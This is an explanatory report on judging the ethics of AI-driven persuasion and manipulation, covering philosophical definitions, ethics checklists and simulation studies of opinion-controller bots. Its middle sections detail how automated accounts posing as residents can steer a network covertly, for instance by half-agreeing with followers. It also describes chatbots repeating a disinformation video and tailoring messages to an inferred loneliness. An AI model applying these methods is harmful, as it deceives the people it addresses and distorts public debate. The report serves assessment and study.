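# Assessing the ethics of AI-driven opinion influence: persuasion, manipulation and misinformation

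## Terms, forms of AI influence and kinds of ethical framework

AI-driven opinion influence is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do. An AI system can do this by talking with a person, by producing text or video that one person sends to another, or by running accounts on a social network. The ethical question is which of these kinds of influence are acceptable, and why. Most such systems are built on a language model, a program that has learned patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers train the model first on billions or trillions of examples, then on narrower data and on feedback that rewards the answers people prefer.

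Concern about persuasive power is much older than AI. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) traces political manipulation from Greek figures such as Callicles and Thrasymachus to Machiavelli, who recommended it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) recounts how printing later spread arguments to a wider public and how broadcasting gave a few speakers a mass audience, which politicians often exploited. By 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith was calling advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". Research on persuasive technology, meaning software that changes attitudes or habits, goes back at least to the 1990s. Fogg and Nass found in 1997 that people can think better of an exchange with a computer that flatters them. Social media then let anyone, including people running fake accounts, reach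 a mass audience, and by about 2019 philosophers and lawyers were writing about online manipulation as a distinct subject. Human labour still limited influence campaigns, and in the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, one percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Generative AI makes such content cheaper and better, but *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) leaves open whether the resulting campaigns change public opinion.

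### Three forms of influence

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can base each message on the person's last reply. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that this lets a system adjust its approach during a conversation, and that a long exchange can shift someone's views in steps too small to notice. At most a small fraction of these conversations are reviewed. A sponsor, meaning the person or organisation whose ends the influence serves, may have instructed the model to argue for something, but a model can also influence people without such instructions. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, whose job was to check the company's model LaMDA for discriminatory language, came to believe that it was sentient, which Google had not wanted. Companies can also design chatbots to prolong contact without trying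 to promote a particular opinion. Microsoft built its companion chatbot Xiaoice to maximise the number of turns in a conversation, and it reached 23 per session in an in-house study, compared with nine in text messaging between people. Burtell and Woodside (2023), who describe both cases in *Artificial Influence*, suggest that a sponsor could later use the resulting trust.

Generated content is harder to recognise as AI influence when people send it under their own names. A campaigner may paste a model's letter into an email, or people may write their own posts and have a model edit them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates the combined effect such edits could have. Its simulations start with real pairs of texts, a person's original and the model's edited version, and run on the structure of real social networks, with some fraction of users adopting the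 editing tool. The average opinion on abortion started out against it and stayed there when nobody used the tool. But the edits leaned in favour, and as more users adopted the tool, the long-run average became more favourable, without anyone in the simulation needing to try to persuade others.

With automated accounts, software both chooses and posts the message. An opinion controller is an algorithm that reads the opinions in a network and chooses what such accounts should say to move them. DeBuse and Warnick (2024), in *A Study of Three Influencer Archetypes for the Control of Opinion Spread*, tested the parts of such a controller. The language model GPT-4 read 25 real posts and scored their support for religion, science and sports from 0 to 1. Its average scores differed from those of twelve volunteers by between 0.023 (religion) and 0.177 (science). GPT-4 could also write a post to match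 a given topic and score, so a controller could use it to turn a chosen score into a post.

The controllers ran in a simulated network of 50 users. At each step, a user's opinion becomes a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions, with more weight on similar opinions, and ties between people who differ a great deal tend to lapse. If the matrix $X_k$ holds everyone's opinions at step $k$ and $W_k$ holds the weights, then $X_{k+1} = W_k X_k$. A "stubborn" controller always voices the target opinion. A "strategic" one voices a blend of its followers' views and the target, and so keeps followers whom the stubborn one would lose. The strategic controller did better when new ties were very rare (a minimum chance of 0.001 per step), but was only slightly ahead at 0.01. Its advantage comes from seeming to half-agree with people, which is a reason to wonder whether such an account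 deceives them. *Speaking of Opinions* (2026) treats a related problem, in which a controller with a limited budget must choose which users to connect to, and interprets these controllers directly as social media bots.

Schroeder and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, the malicious AI swarm, in which AI-controlled agents keep persistent identities and memories and coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone. The agents also adapt to human responses, work across platforms and need little human oversight. Older botnets mostly repeated themselves. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks for Africa, argues that campaigns combining humans and AI are more likely than fully autonomous ones, because effective operations still depend on locally embedded networks.

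The three forms also overlap. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared on X, falsely accusing James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day. Researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the claim to users who asked, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The claim had spread from a social media video to private conversations with chatbots, apparently without anyone at Google or Microsoft intending it.

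### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Suppose Maya wants her brother to give up smoking. *Influence* is the broadest term and covers any way of changing what someone believes, wants or does. For example, he may smoke less simply because he spends his evenings with her friends, none of whom smoke. *Persuasion* is influence that works through a person's mind and that the person can resist, as when Maya talks her brother into trying a week without cigarettes.

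*Rational persuasion* is persuasion by facts and reasons that the target can examine and reject. For example, Maya shows her brother the figures on lung cancer, and he stops smoking because of them. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, uses Mitchell and Douglas's definition, which has four conditions: A causes B to adopt an attitude; A does so only by giving B reasons for it; B adopts it on the basis of recognising at least some of those reasons; and A intends all of this. The third condition is not met if someone hears a case for higher taxes, reads further, and is convinced by quite different reasons, so the speaker has not rationally persuaded them.

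*Manipulation* is influence, short of coercion, that works by tricking, pressuring or bypassing the target's judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Maya manipulates her brother if she sulks and withdraws her affection until he gives in. *Deception* means causing false beliefs for some aim other than truth, and some accounts add that the deceiver must intend it. Maya deceives him if she falsely tells him that his doctor rang with a bad test result. *Coercion* leaves the target no acceptable alternative. El-Sayed and colleagues describe it as influence through "irresistible incentives", such as a threat of violence. Maya coerces him if she threatens to beat him should he light another cigarette.

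*Nudging* changes the setting of a choice while leaving every option open, as when Maya moves the ashtray from the kitchen table to the garden shed. The standard example is a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level. A more troubling one is a surgeon who says that an operation has a 90 percent survival rate, knowing that more patients agree to it than if they hear of a 10 percent fatality rate. Defenders of nudges reply that the surgeon has to describe the risk one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, a chatbot has to select and order the information it presents, but this doesn't justify choosing an order because it sways the reader.

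Writers define "persuasion" differently, which makes their results confusing to compare. El-Sayed and colleagues use it as an umbrella term for rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. They note that some writers extend it to force and threats, while others limit it to rational persuasion. McKenna takes an intermediate position, excluding manipulation, coercion and indoctrination because they circumvent the target's freedom, but including appeals to emotion or identity. By his definition, Maya's sulking isn't persuasion. He also follows the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe in treating persuasion as successful and intentional, whereas Burtell and Woodside drop the requirement of intent for AI systems, with cases like Lemoine's in mind. The umbrella sense is the most convenient for someone starting an assessment, because it lets them say that a system persuades people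 before deciding whether it does so fairly. "Persuasion" without qualification is best read in that sense.

Even with the terms defined, some messages can be hard to classify. McKenna gives the example of a video of modern factory farming with almost no narration. It states no argument, but it seems to give viewers reasons to think the practice is wrong, and a viewer who changes their mind may be responding rationally. Conversely, a historian can write in a sober style but select only the facts that support a favoured cause. McKenna calls that manipulative, although every sentence may be true. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames the client about their body in the same session. An assessor will often have to judge parts of a conversation separately.

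### False content and harmful truths

Another set of terms concerns the content. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder*, a summary of a report for that human-rights organisation, sorts content by whether it is false and whether the person sharing it means harm. *Misinformation* is false information shared without intent to harm, as when an aunt forwards a useless cold remedy. *Disinformation* is false information knowingly shared to cause harm, such as an invented scandal about a candidate. *Malinformation* is genuine information shared to cause harm, often by making private material public, as when a man posts his former partner's messages.

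Wardle (2019), who co-wrote the original report, defines misinformation slightly differently, as false content shared by someone who doesn't realise it is false or misleading. A person who knowingly passes on a false story as a joke is spreading misinformation if the test is whether they meant harm, but not if the test is whether they knew it was false. Both definitions classify the act of sharing more than the content. The Talarico video was disinformation if the people who posted it knew it was false and meant harm, but misinformation when a voter believed it and passed it on. A chatbot that repeats the accusation doesn't fit either category well, because it is unclear what it would mean for a chatbot to realise or intend anything. There is therefore a case for using "misinformation" for any false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to mislead, and keeping "disinformation"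 for content that someone spreads in order to mislead.

### Whether it is manipulation, and whether it is wrong

Calling something manipulation usually implies that it is wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the identification question (which forms of influence are manipulative?) from the evaluation question (is manipulation always wrong, and if not, when and why?). Someone might agree that Maya's sulking is manipulation and still think it excusable because of the harm smoking does. Many philosophers consider manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it is wrong to some extent but other reasons may outweigh this.

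The definition of manipulation and the judgment of how wrong it is constrain each other. If manipulation is every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and it is always wrong, then rational persuasion is the only legitimate way to influence anyone, except perhaps coercion. Charm would be illegitimate, and so would the cafeteria manager's placement of salads. Few people accept that, so most must either narrow the definition or soften the condemnation. The choice matters a good deal for AI, because a broad definition can make nearly every friendly chatbot a manipulator, which is little help in deciding what to stop.

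Influence can involve two kinds of harm. *Process harm* lies in the way someone exerts influence, regardless of the result, while *outcome harm* follows from the changed belief or behaviour. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, to the target's autonomy or the soundness of their thinking, and may also lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm, for example when an AI system gives someone honest reasons to eat more healthily and the person goes on to develop an eating disorder. El-Sayed and colleagues add that even good arguments don't count as rational persuasion if they are in a language or technical jargon the audience cannot follow.

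In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) say that outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the change is bad for the person. If Maya's sulking gets her brother to stop smoking, he has probably suffered a process harm but will also live longer. They also count an attempt as harmful even if it fails. It is easier to accept that a failed attempt wrongs someone than that it harms them, since a brother who ignores the sulking has lost nothing obvious, even if Maya has treated him badly.

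There are practical reasons to look at the process anyway. Outcomes are hard to foresee, since the same advice to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight, but a developer can inspect what a model writes before release. El-Sayed and colleagues also expect that reducing manipulation will reduce bad outcomes, because people make worse choices when something has interfered with their judgement. That may be true, but Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, so an assessment needs evidence of both the tactics and their effects.

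### Kinds of framework

No single ethical framework covers all of this, and the existing ones were developed for different purposes. After showing how easily an opinion controller could run, DeBuse and Warnick turn to professional checklists. The Belmont Report of 1978 gave guidance for biomedical research, and the Menlo Report of 2012 applied similar principles to information technology: respect for persons (including informed consent), beneficence, justice, and respect for law and the public interest. In 2022 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, published nine principles for algorithmic systems, including transparency, contestability and accountability. Such checklists are good at showing what a project has neglected, but they help less with judging the message itself, since a team can document its system and still have it exploit people's fears.

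Democratic theories start with the wider public debate that the messages enter. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted deliberation in which "no force except that of the better argument" counts. Schroeder and colleagues worry that citizens' judgements may not be independent when one operator controls a thousand apparently separate voices.

| Kind of framework | What an assessor examines | Examples |
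|---|---|---|
| Professional checklists | The conduct of those who build, study or run the system | Belmont and Menlo reports; the computing society's nine principles |
| Philosophical tests | Whether an influence is manipulation, and what makes it wrong | Accounts surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy |
| Definitions made for AI outputs | What the system produces and how it is likely to work on a reader | El-Sayed and colleagues |
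| Democratic theories | The effect on public debate and on citizens' independent judgement | Habermas; Schroeder and colleagues |
| Measurement protocols | How often a model uses manipulative tactics, and how far people change | Akbulut and colleagues |
| Legal and company rules | Whether a law or a developer's policy forbids the practice | EU AI Act; developers' usage policies |

These frameworks can lead to different judgements about the same case. For example, a shopping chatbot might sell a lonely customer a small monthly subscription by making them feel guilty about leaving. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output partly by whether it exploits cognitive biases in ways likely to degrade someone's decision-making, and the chatbot's messages plausibly qualify regardless of how much the customer loses. As Akbulut and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act, the relevant prohibition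 applies only where a practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and losing a few euros a month may well not meet that threshold.

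## Establishing who is influencing whom, by what means and to what end

An assessor who dislikes a cause may be too quick to call its campaign manipulative, so it helps to set down the facts before judging the campaign. Suppose a property company wants a town's residents to vote for a new stadium. It hires an agency, which runs thirty automated accounts in the town's online groups and uses a language model to write the posts. An assessor needs seven facts about this or any other campaign.

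| Fact | What to find out | In the stadium campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Who pays, who gives the instructions and who gains | The property company, acting through the agency |
| Target | Whose opinion the sponsor wants to change, and how well they can resist | Residents with a vote |
| Goal | The belief or behaviour the sponsor wants, and why | A vote in favour, because the company will profit |
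| Channel | Private chat, text that people send as their own, or automated accounts; how many people see it | Thirty accounts in local groups |
| Disclosure | What targets know about the sponsor, the machine and the attempt to persuade them | Nothing; the accounts pose as residents |
| Personal data | What the system collects or infers about targets, and who else receives it | Past posts, which show where each resident stands |
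| Optimisation | The quantity the developer built the system to increase | Average support for the stadium in the groups |

It can be harder than it looks to establish who is influencing a user and to what end. Burtell and Woodside imagine someone asking a virtual romantic partner what to have for dinner and getting the name of a restaurant that has paid for the mention. The user seems to be dealing only with the virtual partner, but the restaurant and the chatbot company both have an interest in the answer.

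The quantity a system optimises can also differ from the goal. If the agency is paid by the number of replies, its system may learn to start quarrels about the stadium, which might not win any votes. A sponsor can obtain personal data without buying it. *On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes an algorithm that steers a network towards a chosen opinion without knowing in advance how susceptible its members are. It alternates between interventions that improve its estimates of their susceptibility and interventions that use those estimates to move opinion. An assessor who asked only what data the agency had bought would miss whatever it learned by posting and watching who responded.

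### The TARES test

Most of the questions behind these seven facts come from checklists for human persuaders. Baker and Martinson (2001) wrote one, *The TARES Test*, for advertisers and public relations staff, and named it after the initials of its five principles. They think these professionals confuse means with ends. Higher sales are, in their view, a legitimate immediate aim, but ethical persuasion must also serve a deeper one, respect for the people being persuaded.

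*Truthfulness* applies to the message and requires more than literal truth. An American baking company once implied that its Profile bread had fewer calories than other breads, when it had the same number per ounce and was just sliced thinner. Baker and Martinson want persuaders to ask whether the message gives a reasonable person the information they need, and whether people would feel deceived if they later learned what it left out.

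*Authenticity* means that the persuader believes in the product or cause and would recommend it openly, even to people they love. *Respect* means treating the audience as people who can make their own choices, and giving their interests as much weight as one's own. *Equity* means that the appeal is fair. If the audience has much less information or understanding than the persuader, the persuader should make up the difference, and the audience should know that someone is persuading them and not merely informing them. *Social responsibility* means considering everyone else too, including whether a few well-financed voices are drowning out the others.

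Baker and Martinson call these prima facie duties, meaning that each one holds unless it conflicts with another. They give no formula for resolving such conflicts. The persuader has to rely on moral intuition, guided by respect, and may breach one principle only to uphold another. They also don't say how complete a message must be or which audiences are too vulnerable to approach. Many of their questions are for the persuader's own conscience, such as "Do I feel good about being involved in this action?" An outside assessor can't answer that for an agency, and an agency might answer it too generously.

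Researchers have nevertheless used the test on finished messages. Lee and Cheng, in *Assessing the TARES as an Ethical Model for Antismoking Ads*, applied it to 826 American television advertisements, which generally scored well. This works for television advertisements because every viewer sees the same one, but a chatbot may write a different message for each person, leaving no single finished text to score.

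Asking the audience doesn't solve the problem either. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 people interacted with AI persuaders and rated them on the five principles. One agent helped people book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "Featured". It received an average rating of 5.57 from people who had just taken a tutorial on how developers train language models, and 4.88 from people who had watched a video on the history of AI. Both groups used the same agent setup, so the difference came from what they had learned beforehand. Such ratings are useful evidence of how a system comes across, but they don't establish how ethical it is.

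### Purposes, designers and the rule on misinforming

Fitzpatrick and Gauthier give a shorter list of three questions in *Toward a Professional Responsibility Theory of Public Relations Ethics*, where they hold that a practitioner has obligations to both the client and the public interest. They ask what purpose the persuasion serves, what choices it leads people towards and with what consequences for them, and whether it helps or interferes with their decision-making. An outsider can use these more easily than the TARES questions about conscience. But the consequences may be unknown when the assessor has to decide, and people who disagree about manipulation will also disagree about what counts as interference.

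Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's 1999 principles fit the present subject more closely because they were written for designers of persuasive software. They separate the persuader's motive from the intended effect. Three people might all want a stranger to eat more fruit, one for the stranger's health, another to earn money for the family farm, and the third in the hope that the stranger will eat a bad piece and fall ill. An assessor should therefore record both the sponsor's goal and the motive behind it.

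They propose eight principles:

1. Designers should not pursue an outcome that would be unethical without the technology.
2. Nor should they act from a motive that would be unethical in ordinary persuasion.
3. They must take responsibility for every reasonably predictable outcome.
4. The technology must respect users' privacy at least as much as its designers respect their own.
5. Passing personal information to a third party calls for close scrutiny.
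6. Designers should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
7. The technology must not misinform people in order to persuade them.
8. Designers should not try to persuade anyone of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

The exception to the disclosure rule leaves a lot to judgement. If the agency sincerely believes the stadium will be good for the town, it can argue that revealing the campaign would spoil a worthy goal. The rule against misinforming people has no such exception. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander consider a bathroom scale that understates a teenage girl's weight to lower her risk of an eating disorder. They reject it despite the good motive. People expect others to shade the truth and can sometimes catch them, but they tend to trust machines and have no instinct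 for detecting a machine's falsehoods. If the girl found out, she might stop trusting persuasive technology altogether. In this argument, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander defend the credibility of machines but say little about the wrong done to the girl.

The rule's wording also fits language models imperfectly. It forbids misinforming "in order to" persuade, but a model may invent a fact that nobody asked for. Burtell and Woodside give the example of GPT-3, an early language model, which said that the moon was home to many unique plants and animals. If a stadium account made up an employment figure in this way, the agency could say that it had never intended to misinform anyone. The principle on predictable outcomes covers most of these cases, since the agency could have foreseen that the model would invent facts.

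Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander hold that a device breaks the accuracy rule if it gives users a false appearance of control. By the same reasoning, an account that appears to belong to a neighbour who doesn't exist should break the rule too, even if every sentence it posts is true.

### Where the checklists strain

A press officer who signs a statement can say whether they believe it. In the stadium campaign, the company chose the goal, the agency wrote the instructions, another firm trained the model, and perhaps nobody read the post before it went out, so it is hard to say whose authenticity is at issue. *Ethical Reflections on Persuasive Technology* identifies two obstacles to traditional assessment, the uncertain behaviour of data-driven systems and the number of moral agents involved in making them. Writing about earlier machines, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander held that responsibility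 for a gambler's losses falls on the slot machine's makers and buyers and on the gambler, not on the machine. That still seems the right place to start, but "makers and buyers" may now cover four or five organisations. Each question on a checklist therefore needs a name beside it: who believed the claim, who checked it and who could have stopped the account.

Truthfulness also becomes harder to check, because a professional can read a leaflet before it is printed but no one can read ten thousand conversations before they happen. The assessor has to examine the instructions that produce the messages and a sample of the results. Equity is weakened from the start, because the system processes everyone's posts while a resident reads only a few in an evening.

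Filling in a checklist can also make people think they have met the ethical requirement, which critics call a "tick-box" approach. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, acknowledge this risk and deliberately leave their own checklist incomplete. They use it to start a group discussion about which problems are serious, since a surveillance camera calls for different measures in a prison, an airport and a school. TARES probably works best when used the same way, and Baker and Martinson describe their questions as examples to adapt.

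### How an opinion controller works

The checklists are hardest to apply to an opinion controller, in which software chooses the position and a language model only supplies the words. DeBuse and Warnick describe one in enough detail to follow step by step. In their 50-person network, each person's opinion on each of three topics is a number from 0 (opposed) to 1 (in favour).

In the model, people average their opinions with those of their neighbours, the people they have ties with. To set a neighbour's weight, the model adds up the differences between the two people across all three topics and divides by the first person's total difference from everyone. A smaller result gives the neighbour more weight, and the person's own opinion gets the remaining weight. If all 50 people were about equally alike, each neighbour would get roughly 1/49 of the weight. Someone with ten neighbours would then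 give them about a fifth in total and keep four fifths, so people with many ties are easier to influence. Because similarity covers every topic, an account could also gain influence over residents' opinions of the stadium by agreeing with them about schools and football, which an assessor who read only the posts about the stadium would miss.

Ties form and break by chance, and the model draws them afresh at every step. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between persons $i$ and $j$, the chance of a tie is

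$$\max\left(\frac{s_{ij}^{7}}{\sum_l s_{il}^{7}},\ \varepsilon\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small minimum chance that any two people connect. The seventh power exaggerates differences, so that a person twice as similar as another is 128 times as likely to get the tie, unless the minimum applies. Left to itself, the network divides into echo chambers.

An account can also become isolated without changing its position, because the model measures each difference as a share of the total. Once everyone else nearly agrees, almost all the remaining difference comes from a lone dissenter, and the dissenter's weight falls towards zero. This happens to the *stubborn* controller because it never moves from its target.

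A *popular* controller has no target opinion. It expresses a weighted average of its followers' opinions, and a setting called $\rho$ determines whose opinions count most. When $\rho$ is strongly negative, the controller repeats what is typical among its followers, and DeBuse and Warnick call it a "people pleaser". When $\rho$ is zero, it expresses the plain average. When $\rho$ is strongly positive, it favours the followers who differ most from the rest and is called a "popularizer".

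In blending its followers' views with its goal, the *strategic* controller weights each follower by their distance from the goal, raised to the power $\rho$, and gives the goal itself the same weight as the nearest follower. Suppose the goal is 0, complete opposition to the stadium, and the controller has two followers, at 0.2 and 0.8. With $\rho = 2$, the weights are proportional to 0.04 for the nearer follower, 0.64 for the farther one and 0.04 for the goal. The controller therefore posts at

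$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.2 + 0.64 \times 0.8 + 0.04 \times 0}{0.72} \approx 0.72.$$

The account's followers average 0.5, so an account trying to end all support for the stadium would, for now, post more favourably about it than its average follower does. With $\rho = -2$, which DeBuse and Warnick would call heavy-handed, the same controller would post at about 0.12 and risk losing the follower at 0.8.

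To test the last step, turning the number into a post, DeBuse and Warnick asked GPT-4 for short posts about taking action on climate change, at values from 0.1 to 1.0. The posts read as if ordinary users wrote them, and four of the five they print use "I", although there is no such person. At 0.5 the post was supposed to be neutral about taking action, but it described climate change as having "arguments for and against its existence and significance", which turned a midpoint on policy into doubt about established science. The problem is not limited to GPT-4. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the stance a simulated speaker held, stored as a number, with what the speaker told listeners, and finds a systematic distortion in every model tested, so an assessor who has the controller's settings still needs to read the posts.

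### What the simulations found

In DeBuse and Warnick's 50-person network, average opinion on three topics, labeled red, green and blue, settled at 0.48, 0.44 and 0.52 without any controller. High support was common for blue but not for green. They then added 1, 2, 5, 10 or 50 popular controllers and ran the network for 180 steps. A few people pleasers made little difference, but a single popularizer had a noticeable effect, and with five, the formerly unpopular green opinion overtook blue. With fifty, blue began to recover because it had become rare enough for some of the popularizers to take it up. The operator of a popularizer could truthfully say that the account takes no side and only voices opinions its followers already hold, yet five such accounts changed which opinion prevailed.

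DeBuse and Warnick set the strategic controller's goal at 0 on every topic and tried eleven values of $\rho$ between −100 and 100. Heavy-handed settings lowered the averages somewhat, but the gentle values of 2 and 5 sharply reduced support for blue. In this model, the account does best when it stays close to the people who disagree with it most.

In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) modelled opinion change through conversation instead of numbers. They simulated 200 people by giving language models the profiles of real Reddit users, then added 80 coordinated agents that argued against the majority view for 50 rounds. Opposition to capitalism ended at 35.2 percent with the agents and 2.0 percent without them. The corresponding figures were 20.0 and 7.5 percent for opposition to abortion, and 0.5 and 0.0 percent for opposition to feminism.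 He, Shen and colleagues attribute the pattern to weaker consensus on capitalism, which is puzzling because capitalism had the largest majority of the four topics when no agents took part.

Their tests of individual settings, all on abortion, are more useful for deciding which facts to collect. Five or twenty agents had no detectable effect, and 80 agents that posted only every eighth round had almost none. Reach mattered a great deal. In a separate group of 50, one agent whose posts everyone saw raised opposition from 10.4 to 42.9 percent. When 80 agents left after round 10, most of their effect faded, but when they left after round 30, the outcome matched that of agents that stayed to the end. An investigator who arrived late might therefore find that opinion had changed but the accounts that changed it were gone.

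None of these figures measures how far real people's opinions would move. The participants in the study by He and colleagues are language models, and *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about treating them as stand-ins for people. Networked models usually reached a consensus, but it depended little on their starting opinions, whereas the averaging model predicts a weighted average of those opinions. Networked language models, the averaging model, or both must therefore be a poor guide to human groups.

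### What a single post leaves out

A simplified case shows how much influence can build up from posts that look harmless. Suppose that in each round everyone gives weight 0.9 to the group's average opinion and 0.1 to an account that always posts at 1.0. If $x_k$ is the average after round $k$, then

$$x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k + 0.1 \times 1.0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_k = 1 - 0.6 \times 0.9^{k}$$

when the average starts at 0.40.

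| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average opinion | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

No round moves the average by more than 0.06, but after ten rounds a group that leaned against the stadium is firmly for it. Replacing the weight of 0.1 with any other constant weight above zero would change only the speed. The average would still approach 1.0, because the account influences every resident while its own position stays fixed. The calculation leaves out the possibility that real residents might tire of the account and stop listening.

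The same arithmetic would describe a retired teacher who loves football and never changes her mind. Nothing in the posts or in the movement of opinion distinguishes her from the agency's account. The difference is that the company picked the number 1.0 to change the vote, and an assessor can learn that only from the instructions or from someone who knows them. A strategic controller is harder still to recognise, because its posts track its followers' opinions and resemble the posts of a neighbour who listens. For this, the assessor also needs a record of the feedback loop, showing which opinions the software read before each post and how it chose the next number. He et al. make a related point about platforms, where individual messages look organic and the coordination appears only in the combined result.

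Besides the Belmont and Menlo reports and the computing society's principles, DeBuse and Warnick point to a revision of the Menlo Report by Kevin Macnish and Jeroen van der Ham. The revision was written for cybersecurity and covers industry products as well as research. That scope suits opinion controllers, because a published method is almost ready to use. They also mention guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which add fairness, and a list they credit to the chipmaker Intel, though the reference they give is the US intelligence community's ethics framework. They don't apply any of these to their three controllers.

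Residents can't give informed consent to an account they take for a neighbour, and they can't contest what it does. Under TARES, the strategic controller might pass a sentence-by-sentence check for accuracy, but it fails on authenticity because it voices opinions to keep followers, whether or not anyone holds them. It also fails on equity because residents don't know that anyone is persuading them. Readers can't answer Fitzpatrick and Gauthier's first question from the posts.

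A better purpose would change some of these answers. DeBuse and Warnick suggest that automated accounts could counteract unhealthy echo chambers or introduce people with common interests. If a public library ran a stubborn account to present a neglected view, it could remove most of the objections by saying so in the profile. A strategic controller would be harder to label honestly, since its operator would have to tell readers that the account adjusts its stated opinions to keep them following while moving them towards a goal.

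## Deciding whether an influence is persuasion or manipulation

Once assessors know who sent a message and why, they next decide whether it persuades people fairly or manipulates them. Philosophers have proposed at least half a dozen tests for this. These often give different answers, so it helps to apply all of them to the same messages.

Suppose the property company behind the stadium campaign also runs a chatbot, under its own name, to answer residents' questions. Elena, who moved to the town last year, is inclined to vote no. Over a week the chatbot sends her four messages, all meant to change her mind.

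- The argument: the stadium would pay the town €400,000 a year in rent and would cause queues of about twenty minutes on match days. Both figures are accurate, and the chatbot leaves out nothing important.
- The story: Adam, who is fourteen, spent his winter evenings in a bus shelter until the next town opened a sports hall like the one planned for the stadium. Now he coaches younger children there. The story is true, and the chatbot tells it in vivid detail.
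- The guilt appeal: "If you vote no, you'll be letting down every child in this town."
- The tailored message: many newcomers say that they first felt at home here on a match day. This is true as well. But the software chose the message because it had inferred, from how late and how long Elena chats, that she is lonely. She doesn't know about the inference.

Suppose a campaign manager at the agency approves each message after seeing why the software proposed it. This sets aside the separate problem of whether a machine can intend anything.

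### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a fuller statement from them, in which an influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

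They illustrate the idea with two groups of friends. You love martinis but know you shouldn't drink, and the first group tempts you by openly putting the finest martinis in front of you. The second group wants you to stay sober, so they quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you'll see them. On the hidden-influence view, only the second group manipulates you, even though they steer you towards the better decision, because you can't take account of a plan you don't know about. The first group's temptation is in plain view, so you can struggle with it openly.

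The tailored message is clearly manipulation by this test, because Elena can read all of it and still not know why she received it. The other three are not hidden from her. She knows that the company wants her vote, and she can see what the guilt appeal is for.

That last verdict is the main difficulty, since most people would call a guilt trip manipulative. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* describes a father who thinks his daughter Janice should save her money instead of going to Brazil. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels. Janice may know what he is doing even as she gives in, and nagging and peer pressure are just as obvious to the people subjected to them.

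Defenders of the view answer that if Janice could not resist, her father coerced her, and if she could, she acted on a bad reason that she had every chance to reject. Either way, they say, the decision was still hers. This answer keeps the definition tidy, but it seems strained. Few people would say that the father coerced Janice, and saying that she acted on a bad reason leaves out his part in supplying it.

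Another defense of the view, proposed in different versions by Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield, is that the manipulator hides an intention even when the influence itself is plain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a teenager whose intention in nagging for a new phone is obvious. Whitfield requires only that manipulators be able to plausibly deny their intentions, but the teenager can't do that either.

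It is also unclear what has to be hidden for an influence to be manipulative. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) lists the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the way the message was produced. If hiding how a message was produced is enough, any unlabelled AI-written text is manipulative, even an accurate argument. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised a similar worry about whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Defenders reply that people already correctly assume that the warnings are meant to discourage smoking and work partly through fear and disgust. An influence is hidden when such ordinary assumptions are wrong, so an assessor can check what people assume against what the system does. Elena, for example, probably assumes that the chatbot sends every newcomer the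 same line, but it does not.

### Bypassing or impairing reason

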